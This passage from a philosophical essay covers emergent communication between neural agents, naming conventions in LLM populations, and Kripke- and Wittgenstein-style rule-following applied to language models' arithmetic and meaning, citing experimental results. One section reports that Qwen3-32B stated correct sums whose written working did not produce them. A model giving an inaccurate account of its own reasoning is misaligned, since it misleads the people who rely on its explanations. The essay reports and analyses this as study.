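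| Sender | Receiver: A cup, B bowl | Receiver: A bowl, B cup | Receiver: always cup | Receiver: always bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for cup, B for bowl | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B for cup, A for bowl | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Two of the sixteen combinations are perfect, and nothing about cups or letters makes either one better. Sending A for a cup is right in one combination and wrong in the other.

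To see how learners end up with one of them, let *x* be the probability that the sender sends A for a cup and *y* the probability that it sends A for a bowl. Let *u* be the probability that the receiver picks the cup after A, and *v* the probability that it does so after B. The average payoff is

*J* = ½ + ½(*x* − *y*)(*u* − *v*)

If all four probabilities start at 0.5, both differences are zero and a small change in only one agent does not raise the payoff, so chance has to break the tie. Suppose the sender happens to send A for a cup and the receiver picks the cup. A policy-gradient step of size 1 raises *x* and *u* to 0.73 and the payoff to 0.53. From then on, training increases both differences on average. If they had first succeeded with B for the cup, the same process would have led towards the other code.

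According to *Lexical Consensus* (2026), Luc Steels and colleagues used games like this in the 1990s to show how artificial agents can build a shared vocabulary. Work with deep networks followed from about 2016 under the name "emergent communication", which *GlossoGen* (2026) also uses.

### Agreement about noise

When agents communicate about photographs instead of two fixed objects, it is not obvious what a successful signal refers to. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) gave a sender and a receiver the same two photographs, always from different ImageNet categories. The sender also received a mark showing which photograph was the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. A frozen, pretrained vision network first converted each photograph into a representation that captures such categories well.

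Of 100 pairs trained from different starting points, 96 learned to communicate. The sender's and receiver's similarities between photographs matched each other almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but they matched the vision network's only weakly (0.33). Bouchacourt and Baroni had expected the pairs to keep the vision network's similarities. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the vision network and −0.27 in the sender. The similarity between a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone was 0.02 in the vision network and 0.94 in the sender.

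The agents' representations of photographs from the same category moved apart on average, even though the game never required the agents to tell one avocado from another. This is evidence against something like neural collapse, which should have moved those representations closer together.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with lists of random numbers. The best pair still found the target 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a second version of the game, the two agents in each pair trained on different photographs of the same two categories, which should favour signals for categories. Only 19 of 100 pairs succeeded, and the best of them still scored 87% on random numbers.

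A code can work on noise if it compares the two inputs. If A means "the brighter one" and B means "the darker one", the code works for almost any two pictures, and the same photograph of a cup gets A beside a darker bowl and B beside a brighter one. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped which of two noise inputs was the target, the sender's most probable symbol changed in over 99% of cases. This is consistent with a comparison, but the symbol would also change if the sender had a separate name for each input. Either way, the agents had agreed on how to use their symbols without agreeing on a symbol for any concept like "avocado". *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) remarks that most studies in this field check only whether agents coordinate, not whether they interpret the signals in the same way.

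A game with two candidates is easy because one comparison is enough to find the target. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) used up to 1,024 candidates and messages of ten symbols. When the receiver had to find the target among 1,024 pictures, pairs trained with 64 candidates succeeded 87% of the time, and pairs trained with 1,024 succeeded 96%. Messages from senders trained on the harder game also carried more information. New listeners that learned to identify celebrities from the messages alone were right 15.5% of the time when the senders had trained with 16 candidates, and 44.0% when they had trained with 1,024.

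But the codes worked much less well on a different kind of picture. When pairs of networks trained on ImageNet had to communicate about celebrity portraits, their accuracy fell from 96% to 37%. Two pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by 0.23 points scored 28% and 68% on the portraits. This resembles the copies of one image classifier that differed only under stress tests.

### Codes built from reusable parts

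Suppose the first symbol of a message gives the colour (A for red, B for blue) and the second gives the shape (C for cup, D for bowl). Two agents that have used AC, AD and BC can use BD to name a blue bowl the first time they see one. Linguists call such a code compositional. If each object had an unrelated name, the agents could not work out the fourth name from the first three, so it seems natural to expect that only compositional codes extend to new combinations.

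*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) tested this with objects that had two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The receiver had to reconstruct the whole object from the message, and 10% of the combinations never appeared in training. When the set of possible objects was large, pairs of networks handled the new combinations almost perfectly (set size and accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86). The effect remained when the number of training examples stayed fixed, so the improvement came from seeing each value combined with many different values of the other attributes.

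Chaabouni and colleagues measured the compositionality of the networks' codes in three ways. The positional measure, for example, is 1 if each place in the message carries information about just one attribute. At least one of these measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings, about as many as chance would produce. Most settings had ten runs at most, so these tests could have missed a moderate correlation. The individual codes are better evidence, because in one setting, codes that got over 98% of new combinations right scored anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72 on the positional measure.

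One of these codes shows how a partly regular system can work. It used three symbols for two attributes. The receiver could recover the first attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the second attribute 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but combining it with either of the others raised accuracy on that other symbol's attribute to 100%. It resolved ambiguities in the other symbols, much as "drank from" or "won" shows which sense of "cup" a speaker means.

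Reusable parts aren't necessary for generalisation, but they seem to be enough when they have fixed places. Of the codes that scored above 0.5 on the positional measure, 90% achieved more than 80% accuracy on new combinations.

### New learners and larger populations

A third agent may struggle with a code that two others worked out. Chaabouni and colleagues took successful senders, froze their weights and trained new receivers on their messages. The more compositional the code, the faster new receivers learned it (correlations of up to 0.87) and the better they handled new combinations (up to 0.81). The correlations were weaker, at about 0.35 and 0.50, for a receiver of a quite different design. They suggest that a compositional code may arise by accident and then persist because new agents learn it easily.

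It is doubtful that the advantage of compositional codes is general. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020) replaced the sender with hand-written codes, and on some tasks networks learned a non-compositional code at least as fast as a compositional one. The advantage seems to depend on how well the code fits the task.

Among people, larger groups tend to develop more systematic languages. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect by pairing speakers and listeners at random from populations of different sizes. When all agents learned at the same speed, larger populations did not produce codes that were more compositional or more uniform across speakers.

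How compositional the code became depended on how fast speakers learned relative to listeners. If listeners learn much faster, they quickly master any code that gives each object its own message, so the speaker earns its full reward even if the code is messy. If listeners learn slowly, the speaker does better with messages that are easy to learn. Rita and colleagues therefore gave each agent its own learning speed. With these varied speeds, increasing the population from 2 speakers and 2 listeners to 20 of each raised compositionality by 22% on average. The large mixed populations were still less compositional than the best small population with well-chosen speeds, so size mostly made a good result more reliable.

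The experiments with photographs also found little benefit from numbers alone. The table gives accuracy on new pictures from the same source.

| Setting | Celebrity portraits (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| 10 pairs | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| 50 pairs | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| 50 pairs, speakers copy the best | 92.8 | 96.7 |

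In the last row, the most successful of a few speakers was regularly chosen, and the others were trained to reproduce its messages. This copying gave better results than the plain population in both columns, but the best single pair still did better on ImageNet.

### Conventions among language models

Because language models already have words, researchers can study which word a group of them settles on. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) uses the naming game, in which two agents each choose a name and succeed if the names match. Each agent uses its memory of past games to guess what the next partner will choose. The paper reports that shared conventions arise without central control, and that a committed minority that always uses a different name can overturn them.

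A simplified calculation shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose every ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and uses the name that most of them used. The whole population uses "cup" until 10% of the agents commit to "mug". Ordinary agents rarely meet three committed agents among five partners and switch, so "mug" stays at about 11%. If 25% are committed, a tenth of the ordinary agents switch at first, and the wider use of "mug" leads others to switch. Its share rises from 25% to 33%, 40%, 49%, 61%, 78% and 94% as the agents' memories turn over. The threshold is about 17% under these assumptions and would be different with a longer memory.

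Laboratory experiments with people support a threshold of 25%, according to the same paper. Thresholds observed outside the laboratory range from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

While the minority is small, its members fail in most of their games. After the switch they succeed in nearly all of them, though their own behaviour has not changed. So whether an arbitrary name is right seems to depend only on what the others do. With William Shanks' digits of π, a method that everyone accepted could show that everyone was wrong, but the naming game has no such method.

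### A code read as a language game

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) argue that a code between two networks can already meet the criteria for what Wittgenstein called a language game, meaning words together with the activity they belong to. Their paper is mainly about self-monitoring, and they do not claim that the networks are conscious.

Wu and Xiao trained two networks, each with a private state that had three possible values and was visible to it only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each network had to choose one action based on its own state and another based on its partner's, and it could send one of six symbols or stay silent. The networks chose the correct action for the partner's state 91% of the time with messages and 33% of the time, which is chance, without them. The reward did not specify which symbol should stand for which state,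 and no two of the ten training runs produced the same code. When they paired a sender from one run with a receiver from another, the messages brought almost no benefit on average and did harm in 51 of 90 pairings.

A symbol for a private state looks like the "S" in the diary that Wittgenstein imagined. Wu and Xiao reply that the partner acts on the symbol, so anyone can check whether the use succeeded. The reward, they argue, provides the practice in which some uses are right and others wrong. They leave open whether the networks follow a rule or merely behave in accordance with one.

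The networks clearly use their words regularly and with public success, since an observer who knows the code can predict what the partner will do and see whether it worked. The pairs that communicated about noise also meet these two conditions, so meeting them doesn't require human-like concepts. Wittgenstein wouldn't have required a matching inner item either. The noise pairs were playing a game of telling two things apart, and it would be a mistake to describe it as naming animals and fruit.

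### Correction and a shared way of life

It is less clear that these games involve correction. When Wittgenstein's builder sends his assistant back for a slab, he corrects the one who made the mistake, but the reward in these games doesn't identify which agent made the mistake. Suppose a pair has settled on A for "cup" and B for "bowl". If the sender sends B for a cup and the receiver follows the code and picks the bowl, both agents get 0. They also get 0 if the sender correctly sends A and the receiver picks the bowl by mistake. In both cases the plain policy gradient changes nothing, and common refinements make both agents' choices less likely, including the correct one.

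A population provides some of the correction that a pair lacks. A speaker with an odd code fails with nearly every listener, while each listener fails only when paired with that speaker, so training mostly changes the speaker. Copying among speakers goes further, because the other speakers are trained with the best speaker's messages as the correct answers.

Wu and Xiao's networks can also repair their own messages. Each received an echo of its last message, which noise replaced a quarter of the time. When Wu and Xiao forced a mismatch, the probability that the network would speak at the next step rose by 23 percentage points, and the new message helped the partner. Networks trained with echoes from unrelated episodes showed almost no such response. This resembles correcting a slip of the tongue, but the network only compares the echo with the message it was going to send. If it had attached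 the wrong symbol to its state, the echo would match and no repair would follow, so the network, like the diarist, cannot detect that kind of error.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes a language game as a setting in which participants can recognise uses as correct or incorrect and learn what it is to continue in the same way. The networks do not meet this description, since a low reward changes their weights without any agent treating a use as a mistake. A pupil's training also begins before the pupil can give or understand reasons, but the pupil eventually learns to correct other people, whereas a sender in a signalling game has no move for telling the receiver that it has misunderstood.

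The case that the networks share a way of life is weaker still. People who use the word "cup" also wash cups, break them and offer them to guests. Wu and Xiao acknowledge that their networks have no bodies and stop learning after training, and the experimenters decided what would count as success. Wittgenstein does ask his readers to treat the builders' four words as a complete language, so having only one activity can't rule the networks out. But the builders are people, and readers readily imagine the rest of their lives. Language models get some of that background from the text they learned from. That text also makes it hard to tell how much of a convention among them comes from their own interaction, and it is why Wu and Xiao avoid using them as agents.

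The thinness of the practice matters most for new cases. When a pair of networks trained on ImageNet fails on a portrait, no earlier use, third party or further purpose shows which of the two extended the code wrongly. A compositional code can leave the same question open. Suppose a pair has used AC for a red cup, AD for a red bowl and BC for a blue cup. BD then seems to mean a blue bowl, and a receiver that picks something else seems to have made a mistake. But the earlier uses fit equally well with a code in which A always means "red", while B means "blue" for cups and "red" for bowls, which would make BD a second name for a red bowl.

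## Whether a record of past use settles new cases for a language model

Two networks that have exchanged three kinds of message have little past use to go on. A language model has far more, because it learns from trillions of words, including many of the corrections people have made to one another in writing. But this record is finite, and users constantly ask the model about cases the record doesn't contain.

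### A finite record and an unlimited rule

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument about "plus" and "quus" to language models. The training data correspond to the sums Kripke's speaker has already done, and many functions besides addition fit them. Testing a model on new sums only adds more examples that many functions could fit, so even a perfect score on unfamiliar inputs doesn't establish that the model has learned addition rather than another function.

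Barman and colleagues argue that learning theory does not answer the sceptic. A learner cannot check every number in an endless list, but it can assume that all of them are positive and change its mind if it meets a negative one. It then needs at most one change to end up with the right answer. This works only if "positive" keeps its meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic questions. Barman and colleagues also discuss a proof that transformers can carry out any computable procedure. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

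They then argue that we shouldn't expect a model trained on finite use to have learned to follow rules, and they take the case of quus to predict that its accuracy will collapse outside the training range. This step is doubtful, because Kripke's sceptic makes no prediction. He asks what makes an answer right, and he could ask that even about a network that added correctly at every length tested. How a network handles longer numbers depends on its training signal and inductive bias, and the experiments provide evidence about that whether or not Kripke is right.

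### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman and colleagues fine-tuned each of six language models on 50,000 sums, such as 372 + 158 = 530. The longest numbers in training had between 6 and 30 digits, depending on the model. They tested each model on numbers one to four digits longer than these, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table shows four of the models.

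| Model and longest trained number | Method | Trained lengths (%) | 1–2 digits longer (%) | 3–4 digits longer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| | Digit columns | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Plain text | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | Number code | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Number code | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
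| | Column markers | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| | Number code | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

With plain text, three of these four models were nearly perfect at the trained lengths, but all four failed almost completely at lengths a few digits greater. The other two models, GPT-2 and OPT-125M, got only 30% and 36% right at the trained lengths.

The remaining rows show three attempted remedies. In "digit columns", a program splits each number into units, tens and so on, and a separate component writes the answer starting from the units. The number code leaves the text unchanged but adds a numerical encoding of each whole number to each of that number's tokens. It also uses extra losses to train the network to represent features such as carries. Column markers indicate each digit's place within its number. All three remedies helped, and they helped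 most just beyond the trained lengths.

The column markers contain no information about carrying. They only make it easier to line up the digits, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34%. The sums in training followed the same rule with or without the markers. The markers changed the network's inductive bias, and with it the range of cases covered by what it had learned.

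In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on longer numbers collapsed even though training with the number code improved the network's representations. After that training, a linear classifier could recover the last digit of a sum from the network's representation 84.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% after plain training and 10% by guessing. However, the classifier was used on numbers below 1,000, so this result doesn't show how well the network represented numbers of 16 digits or more.

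Barman and colleagues tried three further remedies on a different task, deciding whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. They prompted Llama-3.1-70B to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first negative number. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. They also trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 40 numbers. Some learned to write out the running answer after each number, and some used a different formula for weighing earlier tokens. When networks wrote out the running answer, accuracy still collapsed, but at lengths further beyond those used in training.

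### Stating a rule and applying it

A model might know a rule and still apply it badly, so Barman and colleagues tested the two abilities separately. They took 214 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and paired each with a problem that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. In one problem, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. In its partner, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 for testing and 53 for calibration, and sells the rest for $17 each. The model first had to turn the egg problem into a formula, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to the laboratory problem, where the correct answer is $3,485.

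The test covered ten models. Two of them, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, were almost equally good at solving the second problem directly, scoring 91.6% and 90.2%. When they had to use their own formula, they scored 86.9% and 72.0%. The direct scores therefore did not show a considerable difference in how well the two models could form and use a general rule.

Larger numbers lowered the scores sharply. When the largest quantity in each problem had thirteen digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formula fell from 86.9% to 43.5%, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%. Both models could still produce the formulas. Of the 191 problems for which Qwen3-32B had found the right formula, it solved 181 with ordinary numbers and 90 with the large ones.

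This decline is weak evidence about abstraction, though. In a control, Qwen3-32B was given the same list of quantities and solved the large-number problems directly, scoring 45.3%. The formula step therefore barely lowered its score, and the difficulty lay in calculating with thirteen-digit numbers. Results were also mixed on a simpler test of 190 addition and subtraction problems. Without worked examples, Qwen3-8B found the right number for 90.0% of them and the right formula for 64.7%. But some much smaller models did better on formulas than on numbers after seeing five examples. A formula also counted as right only if it exactly matched the expected one.

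Correct answers can also come from faulty working. Models were given 500 yes/no geometry problems, with the criterion to apply stated in the prompt, such as the equation for points on a sphere. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the problems, so guessing would score about 50%. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% correctly but gave sound working for only 17.6%. Llama-3.1-70B answered 80.0% correctly and gave sound working for 69.0%.

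In the test of repeated application, five models had to do column addition by applying a rule, spelled out in the prompt, to their own output again and again. Each step removes the last digit of each number, adds the two digits to the carry, and puts the new digit in front of the answer so far. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to 0%.

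When Qwen3-32B gave a correct total, its written steps usually did not lead to it. Asked to add 55,900 and 40,560, it removed the digits correctly but wrote 0 as the new digit at every step, kept going after it should have stopped, and reached a final state that would give 100,000. It then stated the correct total, 96,460. Over 1,000 sums of various lengths, it removed digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the new carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. Of its 594 correct totals, only 28 matched the result of its own steps.

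### Slips and different rules

If a shopper gets the total of a long bill wrong, nobody concludes that he means something other than addition by "plus". People also make more mistakes on longer sums. One could therefore argue that a language model's wrong total is an error of execution, which doesn't show that the model has learned a different rule.

Barman and colleagues partly accept this. They say that limits of memory or precision should make accuracy decline gradually, and they take a sudden collapse as a sign that the model hasn't learned the rule. If a model slips equally often on every digit and gets 90% of five-digit sums right, it should get 0.9⁷, or 48%, of 35-digit sums right. Qwen3-32B got 39%, so accumulated slips could explain most of its decline. The same calculation gives 25% for Llama-3.1-70B, which got none of them right.

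The fine-tuned models are different. Lucie-7B got 98.6% of sums right with numbers of up to 30 digits. At the same rate of slips, it would have got around 97% right with 31 or 32 digits, but it got 13.6%. Occasional slips therefore don't explain the drop at the edge of the training range.

This doesn't show that the network had learned another rule. Someone who learned to add on an abacus with six rods would also get stuck at the seventh digit, because there is no rod for it. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both representing the number and adding it, and that their measurements don't fully separate the two abilities. A model that had learned something like quus would also make errors that follow a pattern, since quus gives 5 whenever it differs from addition, but the accuracy figures don't show whether the network's errors follow one.

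How a person responds when checking a wrong answer helps to show whether they slipped or followed a different rule. A person who slipped withdraws the answer, while the pupil who writes 1,004 after 1,000 defends his. These tests scored only the model's answer, so they leave out this evidence.

Qwen3-32B's faulty steps are good evidence that it didn't get its totals by the procedure in the prompt. But someone using an abacus and someone working on paper also follow different procedures, and both are adding. So the faulty steps cast more doubt on the model's account of how it got its totals than on which function it computes.

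All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. Barman and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the Qwen3 models and provided no calculator. They expect tools or more detailed training could extend the range, and think this fits their view because such methods add structure that past use doesn't supply. That makes the view hard to test, since any method that worked would count as added structure.

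### Whether the outputs mean anything

Calling a model's wrong total a mistake assumes that its plus sign stands for addition, because an output with no meaning could not be wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a model's outputs have meaning, and the main positions differ over what connects words to the things they refer to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information. They argue that a language model's internal states can carry information about the world through text, since people who live in the world wrote it. People learn about quarks and ancient cities in similarly indirect ways.

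For the second condition, they rely mainly on fine-tuning. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, an answer's success depends on the facts, so training preserves states that track those facts. They suggest more tentatively that next-token prediction can sometimes do the same. Networks trained only to predict legal moves in a board game have developed states that encode the position on the board, and these states affect the predictions. On their view, adding a camera or a robot body doesn't automatically give a model's states this kind of content, because the states would still need the right history of selection.

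In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, Wojciech Kryszak objects that engineers also choose the settings of a simple automatic controller because those settings guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for representation, thermostats may have it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept much of this objection, because they don't claim that a system with such states has a mind or understands language.

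A harder problem for their account is that selection works on a finite set of cases. In Friedl and colleagues' example, a state that tracks whether code is correct earns the same reward as one that tracks what an engineer would say about it, until the engineer misses a fault. The history of selection before then doesn't settle whether a state represents correctness or the engineer's verdict. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that a model's contents may be "partly or fully alien", meaning they needn't match human concepts.

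Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, instead looks for the tie between a word and what it refers to in the word's history, using a theory that also comes from Kripke. On this theory, someone gives a baby a name, other people pick it up, and each speaker passes it on. Koch imagines Martha, who has been cut off from the news for years. The first thing she hears about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's false claim that he wasn't born in the United States. If she repeats it, she is talking about Obama, even though everything she believes about him is wrong.

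On Kripke's theory, a speaker who picks up a name has to intend to use it as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new use. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but argues that their design serves the same purpose, because developers build them to continue the use of words in the training text. On this view, a name in a model's output refers to what it referred to in that text.

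Mitchell Green objects that models don't use words "in just the same way" as people, because they place words in a numerical space according to statistics and can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what developers design the models to do, whatever the mechanism. He adds that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone they wouldn't recognise.

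Green proposes that words keep their usual meaning if they are produced with sensitivity to their grammar. A person can say a Swahili sentence about dogs without understanding it, and the words still refer to dogs, whereas dust that settles in the shape of the same letters doesn't refer to anything. Koch replies that sensitivity to grammar isn't enough. Someone whose cough sounds like "go" hasn't said "go", because he didn't intend to produce a word. Green's account would therefore also have to require intentions, which both Green and Koch assume models lack.

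Koch extends his argument to general words. If a model inherits "cup" from the people who wrote its training text, its word covers whatever theirs covers. A model that calls a teapot a cup therefore says something false about the teapot, just as Martha repeats something false about Obama. Inheritance sets a standard that the model can fail to meet, but it doesn't provide a way to meet that standard or settle cases that human use leaves open.

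Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that past use cannot settle what words mean without a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes she has seen the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that, but most people would judge that what she said is false. Her intention, rather than the most natural interpretation, seems to decide which sense of "bat" she used. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" needs a speaker who has some comparison group in mind, such as five-year-olds.

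Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words. Marks and sounds mean nothing in themselves, and countless conventions could govern them. "Boot" means footwear in Canadian English but can mean part of a car in British English, so something has to determine which convention applies when the word appears. They hold that this requires a speaker's intention and that language models can't have the right intentions. They accept that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from the models' outputs.

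The examples are persuasive for sentences whose context leaves several readings open, but less so for a model's answer to a question about how bats hibernate, where the conversation already settles that "bats" is the word for the animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that context is only evidence of what a speaker intends. But that is the point in dispute, since Koch holds that continuity with earlier use can take the place of an intention.

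Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, thinks the debate has concentrated too much on minds, because a word can have meaning by belonging to an existing language even if the system producing it has no thoughts. On one theory he applies, a model can use a name meaningfully but can't be a "producer" of the naming practice, which is someone whose dealings with the name's bearer help keep the name attached to that bearer. Like Molino and Tagliabue, he warns that a collection of texts leaves out the activities that Wittgenstein counted as part of use.

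This warning matters more to the question of correctness than the dispute over intentions does. Text contains the sentence "That's not a cup, it's a bowl", but it usually leaves out the bowl, the person reaching for it, and what happened next, all of which are part of the practice. A model can predict much of what people would say from text alone, but the standard for judging its words comes from the people who still use them.

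### Shared training as a route to alignment

Some philosophers have drawn practical advice from Wittgenstein for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. They start from the observation that people's agreement on how to follow an instruction depends on their having similar psychologies, belonging to the same social groups and sharing a culture. Someone told to pack as many oranges as possible into a crate knows not to crush them, though the instruction doesn't forbid it. Developers can tell a machine not to crush the oranges, but they can't list every such exception in advance, and the ones they do list also need interpreting.

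They therefore propose training on instructions together with examples of people carrying them out in many situations, and giving the machine information about those people's psychology, groups and culture. Alternatively, the machine could act and the trainers could say only whether they are satisfied, so that the machine learns which kinds of people accept which actions. Another option is to build separate systems for people of different backgrounds.

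Nobody has tested this package as a whole, though parts of it resemble existing methods. More varied examples would rule out some unintended rules, as the exceptions in the bird photographs did. Recording who gave each verdict would stop a disagreement between two groups from looking like random noise. Wittgenstein's teacher explains as well as demonstrates, whereas this package withholds reasons. That removes one source of misunderstanding but makes another worse, because a verdict without reasons has the same drawback as any reward.

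The proposal also does not settle which group's use is right when groups differ, and its proponents admit that no method can settle every new situation. Suppose a chess player with one minute to move knocks over some pieces and spends part of the minute putting them back. People who know the rules well can disagree about whether that time should count, and organisers have to decide.

### The two accounts compared

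According to the training-signal account, a network's objective, data and inductive bias explain how it treats a new case. According to the social-use account, the practice of using, teaching and correcting a word makes one treatment correct. The table shows what each account implies in four situations.

| Situation | Training signal | Social use |
|---|---|---|
| An unseen case | The weights produce an answer, whether or not people have settled the case | Existing practice may settle it; otherwise no answer is correct until people decide |
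| A change in usage | The network keeps the old use until new training or the prompt changes its answers | The correct answer changes with the practice |
| A lone deviant learner | Different data, starting weights or bias explain the difference | The learner is mistaken if the practice settles the case, and others can say so |
| The end of correction | The weights stay fixed and the answers continue as before | The standard lasts as long as a practice that people could use to check the answers |

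The accounts differ in practice when usage changes. Astronomers removed Pluto from the list of planets in 2006. If 90% of a model's training sentences say that there are nine planets and 10% say eight, with nothing to indicate their dates, the model gets the lowest loss by giving "nine" a probability of 0.9. But the correct answer has been eight since 2006, whatever the proportions in the text. A model that can work out when each sentence was written can do better by learning that the answer depends on the date.

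Suppose that ten copies of a network differ only in their starting weights, and that nine of them call a teapot a cup. The training-signal account treats all ten alike, because they all fit the labels, and the labels don't settle whether a teapot is a cup. On the social-use account, only the tenth copy is right, because English speakers don't call teapots cups. The agreement among the other nine makes no difference unless people start to talk as those networks do.

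The end of correction is the least clear case. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, who is held to a rule by a continuing practice, with a model under test, which is compared only with a fixed record of past judgements. This is true of a benchmark, but people who use a model go on judging its answers and rejecting some of them, even if its weights never change again. An answer can be held to a standard even if the model learns nothing from the judgement, just as a printed dictionary can contain a mistake.

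The two accounts mostly address different questions. One concerns how the model will apply a concept to new cases, and the other concerns which applications would be correct. Barman and colleagues say that practice fixes the correct extension without revealing what capacity produces it. Kripke objects that a speaker's dispositions to use a word don't determine how the speaker should use it, and for the same reason even a full description of a network wouldn't determine which of its uses are correct.

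The account of meaning as use and the account of learning conflict only if someone uses one of them to explain both what counts as correct and how learners generalise. If "correct" meant "whatever gives the lowest loss", a network trained on photographs with surgeons' ink marks would be right to treat ink as a sign of a dangerous lesion. If meaning as use were a theory of learning, it would predict that enough text produces human-like extensions, which the results on addition contradict for those models. The accounts do depend on each other in one respect. People can maintain a practice only because most learners continue from a few examples in the same way, and their inductive bias explains why they do.

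### Human ratings as correction

The two accounts seem to converge in fine-tuning on human ratings, because the training signal consists of people's verdicts. This resembles the early training of Wittgenstein's pupil, who also learns from approval and disapproval.

A teacher who corrects a sum judges whether it is right, whereas raters usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers can ask raters to judge accuracy alone, which makes their verdicts more like the teacher's, but most of the verdicts in training then come from a reward model. If that model has learned to score longer answers higher, no rater is there to correct the scores.

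Training can also settle a case that the community has left open. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer that bookends are furniture and 40% prefer the answer that they aren't. A reward model that fits these ratings exactly scores the first answer 0.41 higher. If the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, the model that does best on the objective described earlier calls bookends furniture 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% of the time when β is 0.1. At the lower β, the model almost always gives the same answer, even though the raters disagreed and nobody ruled on the question as the Supreme Court did for tomatoes.

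The pupil can also eventually challenge the teacher, which a model can't do with its raters during this training. The developer chooses and instructs the raters, and their ratings stop when training ends.

Correction within a conversation is closer to the ordinary kind. If a user objects that a tea bowl is a cup, the model can defend its answer, or withdraw it and apply the correction to the next bowl. It can also point out the user's mistakes. But its weights don't change, so the correction won't carry over to conversations with other users unless the system stores the conversation or the developer later trains on it.
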